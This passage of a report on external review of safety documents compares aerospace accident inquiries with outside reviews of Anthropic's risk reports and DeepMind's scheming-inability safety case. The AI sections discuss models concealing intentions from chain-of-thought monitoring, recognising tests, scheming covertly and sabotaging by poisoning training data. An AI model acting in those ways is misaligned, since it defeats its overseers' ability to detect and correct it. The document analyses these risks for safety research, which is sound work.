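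The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded the limit. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. This made sense for a random hardware failure, because a spare unit could take over. But the spare ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

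The engineers had considered this kind of error. They wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80 percent of its capacity, so they didn't protect every conversion. They protected four of the seven variables that could cause an error. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they judged them to be physically limited or to have a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4, the variable that failed could not reach the limit.

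Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to this decision and to leaving Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The people who approved the assumption apparently shared the same reasoning, so each extra approval added about as little protection as the spare unit did.

External experts also took part in the project's reviews. According to Lions, the sheer amount of documentation unintentionally "essentially obscured" the assumption from them. An outsider reading the source code would have found three unprotected variables with no reference to the reason, and the specification contained no Ariane 5 trajectory to compare the limit with.

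Testers missed the problem for a related reason. They never ran the unit on simulated Ariane 5 flight data, mainly because the specification they worked from did not include the trajectory. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but in 1992 it replaced them with software models, partly because it considered the units already qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for this decision but thought that relying on earlier qualification or previous use on Ariane 4 was risky.

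The board recommended that people from outside the project join the reviews of specifications, code and justification documents, and that reviews consider the substance of arguments "rather than check that verifications have been made". The second part is probably more important, since external experts had already been involved. The board also wanted the project to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, to make each unit's restrictions on use explicit, and to give justification documents as much attention as code.

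Six days after the explosion, before they knew its cause, the agencies moved to strengthen review. They gave the body that qualifies the launcher more power to investigate and announced specialised audits, according to ESA's *Measures taken after 1st Ariane-5 test flight* (1996).

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and exploded. All 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that fuel had most probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The defence secretary asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to look into the wider causes, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

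Since 2002, regulations had required a safety case for every type of military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a separate defence company, acted as independent adviser. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the executive summary of his review, Haddon-Cave describes a widespread assumption among those involved that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

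A good record over 30 years is weaker evidence than it sounds. A fleet that suffers such a fire once in 40 years on average has a 47 percent chance of going 30 years without one. Conditions had also changed. British Aerospace had fitted the permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling only around 1989, and the RAF flew the ageing aircraft much harder from the late 1990s.

BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". Hazard H73, fuel igniting on the hot pipe, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team did not read the reports carefully and afterwards classed H73 as "tolerable".

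Hazard H73 had a number and an entry in the documents, so it was not a hidden assumption that nobody had noticed. Any reviewer who opened the report could have seen that the entry was unfinished, even one with the same background as the authors. The Nimrod case is therefore good evidence that a signature may mean very little, but poor evidence that outsiders notice what authors cannot.

QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems in the usual sense: it was a separate company with its own engineers. Froome's account of the auditor's role implies that an independent adviser on such a project had no veto, but that hardly mattered because QinetiQ didn't object. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had never clarified its role, and that the project team had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. Each party may have believed that another was reading it.

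The people who flew and repaired the Nimrod had no part in its safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that very few people at the aircraft's base, RAF Kinloss, knew the safety case existed. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and a maintainer who had cleaned up those leaks might have been less willing to call hazard H73 tolerable.

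Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases brought in-house, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. He objected to outsiders writing the safety case, but he wanted more separation in checking it. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) calls for "thorough independence" in regulation and auditing. On this view, people close to the aircraft should write the document and people with no stake in it should examine it, so his recommendations do not appear to conflict with those of the Ariane board.

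Both inquiries also found that reviewers were checking the wrong thing. Haddon-Cave complains that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process and not substance. He notes that Lord Cullen heard the same about railways in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. In the terms used earlier, the auditors were verifying safety cases when they should have been validating them.

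### The 737 MAX and its regulator

The crashes of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019 killed 346 people in total. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which changed how it handled. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added an automatic system, MCAS, to keep the handling consistent with the older models. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall.

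Boeing's design depended on pilots recognising such a fault and countering it in time. During development, the company extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail further, which gave pilots more to counter. The assumption about their response therefore needed reviewing at that point, even if it had been reasonable for the original design.

Two groups examined how the Boeing 737 MAX had passed certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators. The panel published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to Business Jet Traveler, the congressional investigators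 blamed faulty assumptions about pilot response times, among other things.

The review was less independent than it appeared on paper, because the FAA, the government agency that had to approve the design, had delegated part of the work to Boeing employees. It authorised them to approve design changes on its behalf. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes Boeing as "effectively auditing its own design". The international panel found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of these employees, and that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

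The FAA's specialists didn't know enough about MCAS to judge it. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) gives the panel's view that the agency could not have properly assessed Boeing's plans for certifying the system, because it knew too little about what the system did and had limited involvement. Part of the reason was that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) makes the stronger claim that Boeing withheld key information from regulators and pilots.

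According to AirInsight (2020), the congressional staff concluded that Boeing employees had raised concerns about the safety of MCAS and that the company had handled these inadequately or dismissed them. *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (JURIST, 2020) reports that the staff also counted production pressures and a "culture of concealment" among the main causes. Boeing's motives were at least part of the problem. An outside reviewer would have been useful simply as someone a worried engineer could talk to.

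The international panel made 12 recommendations, including more attention to how pilots cope with automation. For the redesign of MCAS, the FAA set up a board of independent experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing. This resembles re-attestation by experts who did not write the specification, except that two crashes triggered it. The safety issues that the FAA (2021) listed in its own review included MCAS's use of a single sensor and its ability to reset and repeat its command.

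### Three ways a review can fail

In some of these cases, no outsider reviewed the work. Boeing's own employees approved parts of the MAX, and the Ariane partners agreed among themselves which variables to leave unprotected. For an organisation with this problem, requiring a reviewer who did not write the specification is an obvious remedy, and even a mediocre reviewer may help.

A reviewer may also receive an incomplete or outdated document. This happened to the FAA's specialists with MCAS, and to any external expert who read the Ariane unit's specification without the trajectory. Even a competent, honest and thorough reviewer can then approve something dangerous.

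In the drug-library example from the previous section, the nurse found 34 of every 50 assumptions the pharmacist had missed, and the colleague found 16. If the nurse sees only a random half of the material, she finds 17, so nearly all the benefit of choosing a different kind of reviewer is lost. In practice, the missing half is unlikely to be random, because authors tend to leave out what they consider settled, such as a trajectory or a unit's past qualification.

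Finally, an outsider may sign without really examining the document, as QinetiQ did for the Nimrod. Adding another outsider does little good if he signs for the same reasons, and may do harm if each relies on the other. Requiring reviewers to record what they read and asked would help more, since QinetiQ would have found it awkward to submit a blank record.

Any of these failures can still end in a signature, so a manager who sees only the signed page cannot tell a thorough review from an empty one. The page would be more informative if the reviewer named the version she had examined, listed the documents she had asked for and not received, and noted which hazards were still open. This would not have made anyone at QinetiQ open the reports, but it would have forced someone to write down something false, which people are often more reluctant to do than to nod at the end of a presentation.

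### Whether a repeat review would have helped

A yearly review of the Ariane 4 software would have correctly approved the value range each time. The assumption became unsafe only when the project put the software on a faster rocket. The change to MCAS was similar, since it made an existing assumption about pilots more demanding. Both cases support reviews triggered by change, but they also show how easily people can miss the trigger. The Ariane software had hardly changed, so a rule requiring a new review after every software update might not have applied.

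By contrast, Haddon-Cave traces the Nimrod's design flaws to about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so they were decades old when BAE Systems began the safety case. By the test suggested at the start, faults this old are a reason for a better first review rather than for frequent repetition. But there was one clear occasion for another review, in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call". Reviews at fixed intervals might also have found the effects of age and heavier use, which safety cases for old aircraft tended to leave out because they described each aircraft as designed.

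All three systems had inherited something with a good record. The Ariane software had worked on an earlier rocket, the Nimrod had flown for decades, and the MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Reviewers can use a good record to justify not asking further questions. Three accidents can't show how common this is, but they suggest that reviewers should ask whether the conditions behind a system's record still hold.

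### Hindsight and missing successes

Readers can learn almost nothing from inquiries about how often review works, because inquiries begin with an accident. Imagine 1,000 projects, each with a false assumption that will cause an accident unless somebody finds it, and suppose that outsiders review half of them. If the outsiders find 80 percent of the assumptions, there will be 100 accidents among the reviewed projects and 500 among the others. If they find none, there will be 500 in each group. Someone who reads only the inquiries into reviewed projects will find a failed review in every one, whether the outsiders caught 80 percent of the assumptions or none. She would have to compare the two groups to tell the difference, and large aerospace projects without any review are hard to find.

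Lions at least mentions the successes, writing that reviews in a programme the size of Ariane 5 deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures". He gives an impression rather than a count, and he doesn't separate what the external experts found from what the project's own engineers would have found without them.

Knowing the outcome also makes a danger look more obvious than it was. Haddon-Cave says that the Nimrod safety case missed obvious risks. A reviewer in 2004 would have seen H73 among many other hazards whose assessment was unfinished, on an aircraft that had flown for decades, and would not have known which one would be fatal. In hindsight, people probably exaggerate how much others should have known, just as they exaggerate how much they knew themselves.

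Hindsight affects some findings much less than others. Whether QinetiQ read the reports is a question about what people did, and the answer would be the same if the aircraft had landed safely. The claim that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss is a judgement about what would have happened. Even the physical cause is only the most probable one, because most of the wreckage disappeared. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems' reply, which used this uncertainty in its defence by saying that the cause "will never finally be determined".

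After the Ariane accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the whole failure, which is strong evidence that a test with the right data would have revealed the fault. The Ariane board recommended both such testing and an additional outside reviewer, but there is no comparable evidence that the reviewer would have revealed the fault. Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations and the government accepted almost all of them, but acceptance doesn't show that they work.

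The inquiries themselves were not wholly independent. The space agencies chose the Ariane board, and staff from both agencies sat on the committee that advised it. The FAA chartered the panel that examined the FAA, and the congressional report came from the staff of one party. The panel's criticism of the FAA is probably more credible because its members had little to gain from embarrassing the agency that appointed them. It is harder to know what any of these investigators left out. A fairer sample of reviews would include those published before anyone knew whether the system would fail.

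## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety documents

Outside reviewers have published several assessments of AI developers' safety documents. None of these reviews was selected because an accident had followed. Most are by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a risk report, a developer argues how large the risks from its models are. A different team reviewed a safety case by Google DeepMind. Risk reports and safety cases are not safety specifications, but both depend on conditions that their authors may have failed to state.

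This sample is also biased, because the developers chose to publish the documents and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of at least some of the reviews.

METR sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue makes a claim meaningfully less certain but doesn't change the main conclusion, and a critical issue probably affects that conclusion.

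### The pilot report on sabotage

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. Two other Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it from outside the company.

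METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. METR saw the full text, including passages withheld from the public, along with sample data from Anthropic's tests for harmful behaviour and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. Soon after starting, it received a draft of the internal review. This probably saved time, but it makes agreement between the two reviews weaker evidence than if the reviewers had worked separately.

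METR also listed ten assumptions that its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, and another was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning might look more honest than it was. Listing assumptions this way is similar to the exercise suggested earlier, deriving the safety requirement from the document and noting each missing fact.

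Anthropic's monitoring relied partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out while still having them. Anthropic first said that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

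This is the closest example in METR's review to the discovery of a hidden assumption. METR could not have found the answer alone, because Anthropic had the training records. But METR asked the question, and it knew enough about how models learn to see why the answer was important.

Other answers were harder to check. METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's replies, to find out whether their accounts matched. It interviewed only one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistency. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model, so some of the review relies on Anthropic's own statements.

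An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, and none that METR rated critical. Some of these 12 were new, so METR must have removed more than 11 of the original issues. METR says that Anthropic addressed many of them.

The three significant issues that remained were these:

- Anthropic argued that a model with harmful goals would show signs of them in its reasoning. METR thought that a model might act on such goals by something like instinct, without ever writing them down.
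- Anthropic relied heavily on tests of the model's behaviour. METR thought the model might recognise when it was being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness, and might do so without mentioning it.
- Anthropic said that certain kinds of sabotage would be too complex for the model, but didn't explain how it had judged their complexity. The answer depends on the company's precautions. Poisoning the training data of a future model might be quite easy if nobody checks the data.

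METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because the model was not very capable.

The falling number of issues helps the report's readers but makes the review less useful as evidence about authors, because the published text doesn't list most of what they had originally missed. The review also comes close to the problem Froome described, in which an auditor becomes part owner of the document.

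### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

METR handled this better the next time. Anthropic wrote a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026, and a revised version dated 3 March. METR reviewed each version separately, published both reviews on 12 March, and advised readers to use the review of the first version. Readers can therefore compare what Anthropic wrote before and after hearing the objections.

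For this review, Anthropic gave METR five passages it had withheld from the public version. METR also had a draft of another internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. In the October pilot, its main disagreement had been about harmful reasoning that a model never writes down, and evaluation awareness was one of several other weaknesses it listed. By March, in a report on a newer model, evaluation awareness had become its main objection. METR also knew of some mildly harmful behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested that there might be more.

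This probably doesn't mean that Anthropic ignored the first review. Evaluation awareness is hard to remove, because a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them will also pass more tests of the same kind. A repeat review can draw attention to the problem again, but someone still has to devise a better test.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had no such record when the model was new.

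### A survey of sixteen employees

The third review dealt with a different danger. An AI system that can do research on its own might speed up the development of still more powerful AI, or of weapons. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Claude model automating research in any field was very low. Its argument can be set out in four steps:

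1. Opus 4.6 cannot easily be made to do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It is therefore not close to automating AI research fully.
3. AI research serves as an early indicator for other fields, so the model is not close to automating those either.
4. The risk from automated research is therefore low for now.

The first step relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had become too good at most of the usual tests for the results to be informative. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found problems with both the survey and the later steps.

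The most important question in the survey of 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1 percent had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45 percent. If all 16 had believed the chance was 40 percent, the survey would have produced the most reassuring result possible. METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

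The survey's title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and according to its first sentence, employees' answers would help decide whether to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might nudge people towards low estimates of the model's ability, but rated the issue minor.

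Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant. According to Anthropic, they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, but an employee who had misread the question and answered "unlikely" by mistake would not have been contacted. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and it rated this issue minor too.

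Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one participant never directly answered the question, even after a follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR wrote in its original review that the summary counted a missing response as a negative one, and it rated this problem significant. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50 percent and one didn't say.

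METR also doubted that people can judge such things reliably, however well the survey is worded. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' work had made it sceptical of what people report about that effect. The small sample was a further, minor issue. If one in ten of the staff who might have taken part believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them 19 percent of the time (0.9¹⁶).

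Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the later steps of the argument. Step 4 follows only if nothing short of full automation is dangerous. METR gave the counterexample of a company where AI systems write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results, while people only choose the direction of the research. The company's research would not be fully automated, but progress might still speed up enormously. Step 3 also needs the premise that AI systems will automate AI research before they automate dangerous work in fields such as biology or cyberattacks. METR thought this was likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

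The premise about full automation is an example of a missing statement about the world, in Jackson's sense. The document includes the conclusion drawn from the model's limits but not the fact that would justify it.

The missing answer is a different sort of fault. Anthropic's staff knew about it, since they told METR. They left it out of the summary, apparently because they felt sure of what the employee had meant. This looks more like the leniency towards one's own reasoning that Trouche and colleagues measured than a failure to notice the problem, and almost any reader who saw the raw answers could have objected.

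METR's original review raised five significant and four minor issues. Anthropic was expected to correct two of them by disclosing a missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. These corrections are much easier than running a new survey or finding better evidence. METR's updated review left out those two issues but kept the other seven, including every objection to the structure of the argument.

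METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

This is better reasoning than the "safe anyway" assumption about the Nimrod. Many people were trying to get as much work out of Opus 4.6 as they could, so someone would probably have noticed if it had been able to replace researchers. But this evidence only became available after the release, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to release the next model.

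METR rated none of these issues critical, but wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some of them critical if the answers had not reassured it. The severity ratings therefore measure how much each issue mattered given everything METR knew by April. They understate how weak the document was by itself, which is what an attestation would cover.

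### Nine weeks from start to publication

METR began the review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic sent it a non-public supplement to the report. It sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft of the whole review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent the original and updated versions to Anthropic, which checked them for confidential information and removed nothing. METR published both on 8 May.

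METR took 19 days to draw up its first list of disagreements and another 44 to discuss them, write them up and get the text cleared. It had a head start because it already knew the model and some of the material from the March review. A developer who wanted outside criticism before making a decision could have had a useful list in under three weeks, although publication took nine.

The delay mattered because by then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR notes that neither the risk report nor its review covers that model. The argument about Opus 4.6 depended on what Opus 4.6 could not do, so it did not automatically apply to a stronger model.

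### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations two possibilities that METR had raised about the pilot: evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes. One of the report's supporting claims still relies on the same kind of alignment assessment that METR had questioned, so the problem remains. But because the report discloses it, a later reviewer can check whether anything has been done about it.

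The August report also includes Claude's review of its section on misalignment. Claude is an odd choice for an independent reviewer of that section because it is about whether Claude models can be trusted.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the same section for METR on 20 October. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check. Reviewers who work from a document alone can test its reasoning but would have trouble detecting a false statement of fact, such as the one about training pressure in the pilot.

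The review of 5 November went much deeper. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed the people who build them. This review was separate from the employee-like access that Anthropic announced for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

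The claim they examined was again about automated research, but Anthropic now had a different threshold. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company would reach it when AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. This threshold at least avoids the premise that METR had criticised in May, since AI can double the pace of research without automating all of it.

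Anthropic had said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This disagreement was sharper than the one in May, when METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it. METR now also doubted a conclusion that determines when the company should have stronger protections in place.

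METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though it could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. With that much uncertainty, a model could be well short of the threshold or well past it, which may be why METR wrote "plausible" rather than "likely".

Readers cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could also help other companies go faster. He added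 that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

In the pilot, METR had judged the redactions small and justified. The November review drew on far better evidence, but the public could see far less of it. For outsiders, the review is mainly an attestation by a competent body, and they have to decide whether to trust it. Mother Jones reports that some critics hesitate to do so because METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation. METR contradicted the company on the threshold, which counts somewhat against that worry.

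### A safety case for a model that cannot scheme

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had almost none of this access. The safety case, published in 2025, argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Six people from a volunteer-style taskforce, a university and a nonprofit examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

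The core of the safety case is a short deduction. Let H stand for "the model causes severe harm by scheming", T for "it is as good at stealth as the best humans" and A for "it has enough situational awareness", meaning that it understands what it is and what circumstances it is in. DeepMind's argument is then

H → (T and A)

not T, or not A

therefore not H

The first line means that severe harm requires both abilities, and the second means that the model lacks at least one. The conclusion follows if both are true, so a reviewer has to ask whether they are true and what exactly the terms mean.

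The reviewers first examined the safety case's terms and found that it did not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left society to decide what qualifies. The reviewers needed something more definite, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The document didn't describe the system precisely either. "The model" could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its long-term memory, tools and safeguards. A model that can run programs can do things it can't do in a plain conversation, so evidence from one setting may not apply to the other.

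DeepMind said its safety case covered "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. A mistake in Android code could affect a large part of the world, so the reviewers thought the wider reading would call for much stronger evidence and several layers of protection.

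The reviewers also asked how long the safety case would remain valid. DeepMind tests its models at intervals, and if one stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next test will too. The reviewers objected that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that models must lack for the argument to hold. A model that understands its situation better, for example, is a more useful product. They wanted DeepMind to state in the safety case what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

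A developer could improve on a fixed expiry date by tying review to the assumption that is likely to fail. For example, it could write that the argument lapses and must be reviewed again as soon as a model passes a certain number of the stealth tests. At Ariane, a note that the value range held only for Ariane 4's trajectory would have been a similar trigger for review.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

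The reviewers tested the first line of the deduction by looking for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got through the ordinary checks, and nobody at either company had to deceive anyone.

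Of the two examples, only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which sets a minimum of $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half that. Both were accidents, but the safety case was about deliberate harm. DeepMind could answer that an honest mistake gets through because nobody is trying to hide anything, whereas a schemer would have to disguise its intentions.

But a schemer would not need to disguise them well if its sabotage looked like a mistake. The examples also contradict a claim DeepMind used to support the first line, that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this claim as threat modelling and examples. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph arguing from the fact that companies have generally managed to stop their employees from sabotaging them. They considered this an intuitive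 analogy, and the CrowdStrike case shows that an analogy is not enough to support the claim.

The claim about situational awareness also had weak support. DeepMind cited two works as evidence of an expert consensus that at least basic situational awareness is necessary. The reviewers thought these works showed at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

The second line of the deduction rests on tests that the model failed. Two of the reviewers assessed this evidence using confirmation theory, under which evidence supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose that a model without the ability fails the tests 95 percent of the time, and that a model with the ability fails 60 percent of the time because it sometimes hides what it can do. Someone who initially thought both possibilities equally likely should be only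 61 percent sure after a failure that the model lacks the ability. The exercise made the two reviewers look at the evidence from several angles, which they found valuable, but the results were not directly useful because the numbers in such a calculation are usually guesses.

Besides checking DeepMind's argument line by line, the reviewers worked out their own routes to severe harm. In one, a current model weakens the company's safeguards and a later model takes advantage of this. That can happen without any scheming by the first model if employees come to rely on it too much. The reviewers also built counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the safety case, by brainstorming alternatives to DeepMind's account and developing the three most promising ones. This resembles a premortem, except that each objection has to become a full argument with claims and evidence, which makes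 it harder to present a vague worry as a finding.

Some of the criticisms may be unfair to DeepMind. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a deployment or had published it only as research, in which case it had less need of an expiry date. DeepMind may also have had an unpublished system description or hazard analysis. Because the reviewers had so little contact with the company, they could not show that it had never considered what the document left out. They praised the paper for setting out its argument more openly than most comparable documents, and this openness allowed them to find many of its faults.

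### Fresh eyes or expertise

These reviews show that outsiders can find serious gaps in documents that capable people wrote with care. The outsiders had not written the documents, but they also differed from the authors in what they knew, how they worked, and how many hours they spent looking for faults. Any of these differences could help explain why they found the gaps.

The gaps in the scope of DeepMind's safety case are the weakest evidence for the value of outside review. The reviewers found them by comparing the document with published expectations, drawn from other safety-critical industries, about what a safety case should define. DeepMind could have used the same guidance. It would have prompted the company to define severe harm and describe the deployment, in a small fraction of four person-months.

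Expertise seems to explain some of METR's objections. Its doubts about surveys came from its own trials, and a newcomer to the report would not have had them. Asking about training pressure likewise required knowing how a model might learn to conceal its reasoning. Anthropic's own researchers presumably knew this too, so the difference there may have been that METR had a reason to ask for details, while the researchers had already answered the question for themselves.

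The CrowdStrike example supports the same conclusion. The outage was news around the world, so DeepMind's authors had almost certainly heard of it. They probably didn't connect it with their claim because they were looking for reasons the claim was true. The reviewers set out to refute it. An author can try to refute her own claim too, but the chess experiments suggest that her first idea may make this harder.

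The survey's answer scale is the best evidence that a reviewer's distance from the work can help even without expertise. It takes no special training to see that "less than 50 percent" is a poor way to establish that a risk is very low. Anthropic colleagues who presumably knew the subject also reviewed the report, and the survey still served as the main evidence. They may have noticed the problem and accepted it under time pressure, in which case METR added the freedom to object in public.

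Before the structured work began, each of the six DeepMind reviewers read the safety case alone and wrote down their concerns. Those lists could help distinguish between these explanations. None of the six had written the safety case, so if an engineer and an AI researcher listed quite different concerns, their backgrounds would probably explain the difference. Concerns that all six listed would be better evidence that not having written a document helps reviewers see its problems, especially if authors given the same guidance and the same number of hours still missed them. None of these reviews compared reviewers with authors in this way.

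## How safety-critical industries organise periodic independent review

Laws and technical standards determine who must review the safety documents of a refinery, an oil platform or a nuclear power station, and how often, whereas Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose to let outsiders review theirs. IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to process plants such as refineries, deals most directly with safety specifications. Its assessors examine a "safety requirements specification", which lists what each automatic safety function must do, how fast, and under what conditions. The other rules in the table mostly concern safety cases, hazard analyses or software.

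| Rule | Who reviews | How often | What prompts an earlier review | What the review produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 (process plants) | A team with at least one senior person from outside the design project or, later, outside the system's operation and maintenance | Before start-up, then at regular intervals, for example every five years | A modification to the safety system | A report that recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection |
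| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | Someone whose required distance from the authors depends on the risk | During development; no fixed interval afterwards | A change to the system | A report that recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection |
| NASA independent verification and validation | A body separate from the developer | Throughout development | New drafts | Regular reports, and a signature to close each problem |
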